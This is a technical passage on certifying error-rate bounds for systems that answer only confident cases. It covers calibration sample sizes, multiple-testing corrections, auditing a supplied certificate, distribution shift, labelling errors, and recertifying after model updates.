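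The ordered tests rarely stop at their first threshold here, because the share of all requests that get a wrong stored response can only fall as the threshold rises, and every bound uses all n calibration cases, however few requests the system answers. With selective risk, they can stop there when the bound rests on a few dozen accepted cases.

A bound that uses the observed variance can be looser than one that ignores it. On NyayaBench at a 20% target, empirical Bernstein bounds certified less coverage than Hoeffding's with either correction. Empirical Bernstein bounds include a term that shrinks like 1/n and doesn't depend on the variance. With 134 calibration cases and 100 thresholds, that term alone is 17.9 points, more than the whole Hoeffding margin of 16.1. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a sample size below which a slightly different version of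 the bound is looser than Hoeffding's, whatever the variance. For one threshold at δ = 0.1, that size is about 34 accepted cases.

The tables show a mixed result for betting bounds, although Basu writes that they were the tightest on all four data sets among the methods that use no data from elsewhere. On MASSIVE, the exact binomial bound certified more coverage than the betting bound at a 10% risk target, and at a 1% target it certified 48.5% against 6.0%. This is probably because the gambler's stake is capped at one half. To rule out a risk of 1%, the capital has to grow tenfold. Each case without an error multiplies it by at most 1.005, so 549 such cases can raise it to about 15 times its starting value, but a single error then cuts it nearly in half, to below 10 times. The betting bound therefore tolerates no errors at that target, whereas the exact bound tolerates two.

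Starting the stakes from the MASSIVE data helped on NyayaBench only at a 5% target, where it raised coverage from 5.5% to 6.9%, a difference of two of the 146 test requests. The tables come from one split per data set, so small differences between methods could easily change with another split.

Basu repeated the MASSIVE comparison with smaller calibration sets, using 20 subsamples of each size and a 10% target. Ordered Hoeffding tests first certified thresholds at 150 cases, where their average coverage was 62%. Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound certified nothing until 400 cases, where its average coverage was 58%.

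### How many labelled cases to collect

A larger calibration set narrows the gap between pointwise and simultaneous bounds in percentage points, but not in proportion. If the error rate at t₃ stays at 3%, the pointwise bound and the bound on a grid of 100 are:

| Calibration cases n | Pointwise bound | Grid of 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 6.0% | 1.6 points |
| 4,000 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.7 points |
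| 10,000 | 3.4% | 3.8% | 0.4 points |

At every size, the grid bound is about twice as far above 3% as the pointwise bound. Under the normal approximation, a level of 0.05% corresponds to 3.29 standard errors and a level of 5% to 1.64. Standard errors shrink like 1/√n, so the grid of 100 needs about four times as many cases to match the pointwise margin.

The next table shows how much coverage each method could certify at a 5% target if the calibration counts matched the example's curve exactly. It assumes that errors are spread evenly between the original thresholds, testing starts at 20% coverage, and the user's list includes a threshold at the limit.

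| Calibration cases n | Fixed order of tests | Half sample | Grid of 100 | DKW ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | none | none | none |
| 1,000 | 64% | 52% | none | none |
| 2,000 | 69% | 64% | 60% | none |
| 4,000 | 72% | 69% | 65% | none |
| 10,000 | 75% | 73% | 70% | none |
| 50,000 | 78% | 77% | 75% | 69% |

The population curve crosses 5% risk at 80% coverage, so no valid method can reliably certify more coverage than that. For the fixed order, the shortfall from 80% halves each time the calibration set quadruples, from 16 points at 1,000 cases to 8 at 4,000. The choice of method therefore matters most below a few thousand cases. At 1,000 cases it determines whether the user gets any certificate, but at 50,000 the fixed order certifies only three points more coverage than the grid of 100.

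These entries are optimistic as forecasts. At the limit, a threshold passes only about half the time, because half of all calibration sets contain more errors than expected. A user who wants a 90% chance of certifying a particular threshold can plan with a standard formula. If the true risk there is r and the target is α, the number of accepted cases needed is roughly

m = [(z √(α(1 − α)) + 1.28 √(r(1 − r))) / (α − r)]²

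where z is 1.64 for a single test at 5%, 2.33 for a grid of five and 3.29 for a grid of 100. The 1.28 comes from the 90% chance of passing. Dividing m by the coverage gives the number of labelled cases. With r = 3% and α = 5%, a single test needs about 830 accepted cases, or 1,400 labelled ones at 60% coverage. After adjusting for whole-number error counts, the requirements for t₃ are:

| Method | Labelled cases for a 90% chance of certifying t₃ |
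|---|---|
| Fixed order of tests | about 1,450 |
| Grid of five | about 2,200 |
| Half sample, if the other half leads to t₃ | about 2,900 |
| Grid of 100 | about 3,500 |
| DKW ratio | about 18,000 |

The gap between the true risk and the target affects the number of cases needed even more than the method does. If the true risk at t₃ were 4% instead of 3%, a single test would need about 3,700 accepted cases, or 6,200 labelled ones. The user needs an estimate of r, for example from an earlier batch of cases. An optimistic estimate deserves suspicion because the number of cases needed grows so fast as r approaches α.

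As a rule of thumb, Basu suggests a calibration set of at least about 120 labelled cases for ordered Hoeffding tests at a 10% target, or 350 with the union bound. At these sizes the margin has only just fallen below ten percentage points, so a threshold would need almost no errors to pass. An exact binomial test at the same δ of 0.1 can certify the 10% target with 22 error-free cases.

A user who labels more cases whenever the certificate fails and then tests again also needs a correction for repeated testing, unless each test uses only fresh cases. *ShiftGuard* uses the first 250, 500 and 1,000 images of the same calibration sample in its evaluation, and δ covers every combination of score, threshold and sample size.

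On a grid of 100 thresholds, planning for three sample sizes raises the number of bounds from 100 to 300, but it raises the bound at t₃ only from 6.0% to 6.3%. With a fixed order of tests, each sample size is tested at a level of 1.7%, and t₃ still passes at 1,000 cases because its p-value is 1.1%.

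## Checking a certificate and knowing when it no longer holds

A supplier or another team may hand over an operating point as a threshold, a coverage and a bound. Whether the bound is valid depends on what whoever computed it fixed beforehand, what they tried, and which cases they used for each step, none of which can be read from the three numbers.

### What to ask for

1. What did the makers freeze, and when? The list should include the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the confidence score and the rule for judging an answer correct.
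2. Which cases did they use to choose the threshold, and which to certify it? How did they sample them?
3. How many combinations did they try on the certifying cases? This is K.
4. How many certifying cases did the system accept at the chosen threshold (m), and how many of those did it get wrong (k)?
5. What are δ and the target risk, and which method produced the bound?

The rule for judging answers matters most with free text, where an answer counts as correct if a matching rule accepts it. Lin and Dong require users to fix this rule before calibration and not change it afterwards. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, also recommend storing the model's raw output, because a later change to the answer-extraction program can change the audited system without anyone noticing.

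Sampling settings are on the list because a language model can give different output each time it runs. Mohammad and colleagues traced over 80% of the instability in their detectors' verdicts to random seeds. Averaging over several runs makes a score more stable, but the average is a new score and needs its own certificate.

The receiver can recompute the bound from m, k, K and δ. At t₂ in the running example, k = 8 errors in m = 400 accepted cases give a bound of 4.3% for K = 5 and δ = 0.05. A stated bound below the recomputed one needs an explanation.

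The bound must also be on selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026), a paper on 3D object recognition, at first supported its certificate only with calibration error, which measures whether, for example, predictions scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Calibration error does not directly measure selective risk. The paper now reports a selective risk of 2.1%, with an upper bound of 4.8%, at 74.6% coverage.

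### Counting the whole family

K counts every combination of settings, such as score, prompt and threshold, that the makers could have chosen after seeing its results on the certifying cases. If a team tried three scores and four prompts on the 1,000 cases of the running example, each with the same five thresholds, K would be 60 and the bound at t₃ would be 5.9% instead of 5.04%. With a fixed order of tests, the team would need twelve sequences at a level of 0.4% each, and t₃ would fail because its p-value is 1.1%. Combinations tried only on separate development cases don't count.

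*ShiftGuard* shows how to do this count. It compares five confidence scores for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using separate images for training, for fitting the scores and for calibration. Each score has 21 candidate thresholds, taken from the images used for fitting. With three calibration sizes, the family has 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules, each tested at level 0.05/315. As with any band, the two target risks do not add to the count. The table shows the coverage on 10,000 test images at a 5% target risk for three of the scores.

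| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted probabilities | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance from typical images of the predicted class | none | none | 62.0% |
| Both signals plus the highest probability | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

At this level, a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 171 images to certify an error rate of at most 5%. With 250 calibration images, the entropy score accepted 178 with no errors, which was just enough. With 1,000, it accepted 846 with 15 errors, for a bound of 4.0%. This bound has to account for the other scores too, because the study compared them on the same images. Counting only the 21 entropy thresholds would have given an invalid bound of 3.5%.

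The observed error rate on the test images was 2.05%, but a receiver should not accept this number in place of the certified bound. Despite its name, the study contains no results on changed images. Its code can corrupt images, but the list of corruptions for this run was empty, and the author makes no claim about shift.

Li and Long measured what happens when a bound ignores the number of recipes compared. Their systems solve school mathematics problems by sampling several solutions and combining them, and a recipe is a choice of prompt, temperature, number of samples and combining rule. They drew 3,000 random calibration sets of 150 problems, picked the best recipe on each, and computed an ordinary 95% bound for it. On two grids of 25 and 27 recipes, the error rate on the remaining problems exceeded the bound about 22% of the time. For recipes fixed in advance, it did so between 4% and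 7% of the time on average.

### Auditing the procedure

A large labelled data set allows a direct test of whether a procedure keeps its promise:

1. Treat the labelled set as the population, and compute the true risk at every threshold from all of it.
2. Draw n cases at random, with replacement, as a calibration set.
3. Run the whole procedure on them, including the choice of prompt, score and threshold.
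4. Record a failure if the true risk at the chosen threshold is above its bound. If the procedure certifies nothing, record no failure.
5. Repeat, and compare the share of failures with δ.

If a person makes the choice by judgement, someone auditing the band can instead record a failure whenever any bound on the list is too low. This accounts for every choice the person could have made.

A few hundred repetitions are enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% failure rate. An auditor who runs 250 repetitions and rejects the procedure if 19 or more fail will wrongly reject a procedure with a 5% failure rate in about one audit in 20, and will catch one with a 10% failure rate in about 92% of audits. With 50 repetitions and a similar rate of wrong rejections, the auditor would catch the 10% failure rate in only 38% of audits.

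A procedure may pass this audit just because the curve is steep, so the auditor should repeat it after shuffling the scores among the cases, which makes the true risk the same at every threshold. After shuffling, picking the lowest of five pointwise bounds would fail up to about 13% of the time, or about 32 times in 250.

Repeated splits of a small data set give a misleading failure rate for a bound. Suppose the auditor splits 2,000 cases in half, calibrates on one half and measures risk on the other. When the calibration half has unusually few errors, the other half must have unusually many, so a valid 95% pointwise bound appears to fail about 12% of the time. If the auditor instead compares the bound with the risk in all 2,000 cases, it appears to fail only 1% of the time, because the calibration half makes up half of those cases. More splits make both figures more precise but do not correct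 them to the true 5%.

Counts of past successes can mislead in a similar way. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) reports that a system for updating network intrusion detectors let through no harmful updates in 506 decisions. If the decisions were independent, this would put the failure rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But many of them share random seeds, so the paper does not claim this bound.

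### When the cases change

The guarantee applies to the population that supplied the calibration cases. Zhou and Wang tested the effect of changing the population by simulating six groups of cases with different error rates and scores. When they mixed all the groups in calibration and testing, the risk at thresholds set with a corrected exact bound never exceeded the 10% target in 100 runs. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same method exceeded the target in 27% of runs, although the guarantee allows at most 10%. Running both tests on the same data shows that the change of groups caused the excess, rather than an error in the code.

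They found the same mechanism in a detector of AI-generated images, with a 20% target. Whether the certificate failed depended almost entirely on which image generators were missing from calibration. It never failed when the test set included images from at most one of the three hardest generators, and it always failed when the test set included images from all three.

The first sign of a shift is often a change in coverage, which can be measured without labels. At t₃ the system answered 60% of the calibration cases. If it answers only 50% of the next 1,000, the gap is more than four standard deviations. But risk can rise while coverage stays the same, so someone should also label a random sample of answered cases. With 200 labeled cases and a 5% risk target, 16 or more errors is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. A sample reaches that threshold about 4% of the time if the risk is exactly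 5%, and 86% of the time if it has risen to 10%. Twelve monthly checks would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time at a risk of exactly 5%, so regular monitoring needs its own correction. After a real alarm, it is safest to send all cases to a person until there is a new certificate based on recent cases.

A pooled bound can also hide a high error rate in a subgroup, even when nothing has changed. At one threshold in the image experiment, the error rate among accepted images was at most 2% for two generators and 23–30% for two others. A user who cares about particular groups should name them before seeing the labels, compute a bound for each and count every bound in K. Certifying a 5% error rate at one threshold in each of five groups requires at least 90 accepted cases per group, even if none is an error. Zhou and Wang used the strictest threshold that any group required.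 In the simulation, this reduced failures from 27% to 1%, but it also reduced coverage from 62% to 2%.

### Wrong labels and dependent cases

A certificate bounds only the rate of errors that the labeller marks. If the labeller misses a third of the wrong answers, a 5% certificate allows a true risk of up to 7.5%.

Automatic checks are a common source of such mistakes. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* examined 314 formal proofs that a system had produced for mathematics problems. An automatic check rated 74% of the proved statements true and nontrivial. A manual audit of 45 examples suggested that only about 43% expressed the original problem, though this figure is rough because one person did the audit. The study's own risk bounds don't depend on the automatic check, because it judged final answers against reference answers. A team that used the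 check for its labels would have certified something other than the correctness of its answers.

Rechecking a random sample of accepted answers marked "right" helps estimate how many of all such answers are actually wrong. If a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, we can conclude only that the overall share of wrong answers is below 1%, with a failure probability of 0.05. The user should then add one percentage point to the certified risk and add together the failure probabilities of the two bounds.

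The binomial formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 600 cases accepted at t₃ come from 120 customers with five questions each, and errors on the same customer's questions have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the error count then doubles, so the data are equivalent to about 300 independent cases with 9 errors. The pointwise bound rises from 4.4% to 5.2%, and t₃ no longer meets the target. Sorting the errors by customer, document or day shows whether they cluster. The simplest remedy is to sample one case from each source.

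### Updating the system

A new model version needs a new certificate, but reusing the old calibration cases is a problem because the developers may already have learned from them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for medical software. In its setup, developers learn only whether each update passed. Each update can depend on all the earlier pass-or-fail results, so four updates have 15 possible tests (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) and ten have 1,023.

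Dividing δ among all of these is valid, but with ten updates it raises the number of error-free accepted cases needed to certify a risk of 5% from 59 to 194. Feng and colleagues reduce this requirement by passing the share of δ from each approved update to later ones, much like the fallback procedure, and by accounting for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good updates than the plain correction. If the developers see the error counts or the curve itself, there are far more possible histories, and this correction no longer covers them.

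Reuse is worse if the developers train on the old calibration cases. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) points out that a score fitted to earlier calibration cases can be unusually favourable on those cases. The cases then no longer resemble new ones. Using fresh cases for each version avoids both problems, but the chance that at least one certificate is false still grows with each version.

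A system that retrains itself needs regular checks even if its cases stay the same. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), correcting the predicted probabilities once didn't keep one type of continually retrained model accurate over time, although the population had not changed.

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices plan updates in advance. The plan must specify the changes and the acceptance criteria, and the agency recommends telling users about each change, for example in a version history. In its reissued guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency also asks for test data that are independent of the data used for training and tuning. Sample splitting provides such data directly. With a band, the manufacturer chooses and certifies a threshold on the same cases, and would probably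 have to explain why this is valid.

### Wording the certificate

For t₂ in the running example, a certificate from the grid of five could read:

> The system answers a case if its score is at least t₂ and otherwise passes it to a person. The developers drew 1,000 cases at random from those received between January and June. Before labelling them, they fixed the model, the prompt, the score and five thresholds, and they tried nothing else on these cases. At t₂ the system answered 400 cases and got 8 wrong. The upper bound on the error rate among its answers is 4.3% for cases from the same source. The method gives a bound that is too low for at most 5% of calibration samples. The bound does not apply to later versions, other sources, particular subgroups or single answers.

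The 95% describes the method, although readers often take it to mean that each answer is 95% safe. The 4.3% is a limit on the average error rate over many answers, so 10,000 answers could include about 430 wrong ones and still be within it. Some answers are riskier than others. Among the 400 accepted calibration cases, the error rate was 1% in the more confident half and 3% in the less confident half. A small batch can also exceed the bound. If the true risk is 4.3%, a batch of 100 answers contains eight or more errors about 7% of the time.

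A second mistake is to apply the bound to cases the system did not accept. The study of formal proofs names this as its main risk. Some systems pass these cases to another model instead of a person, and the certificate doesn't cover that model's answers.
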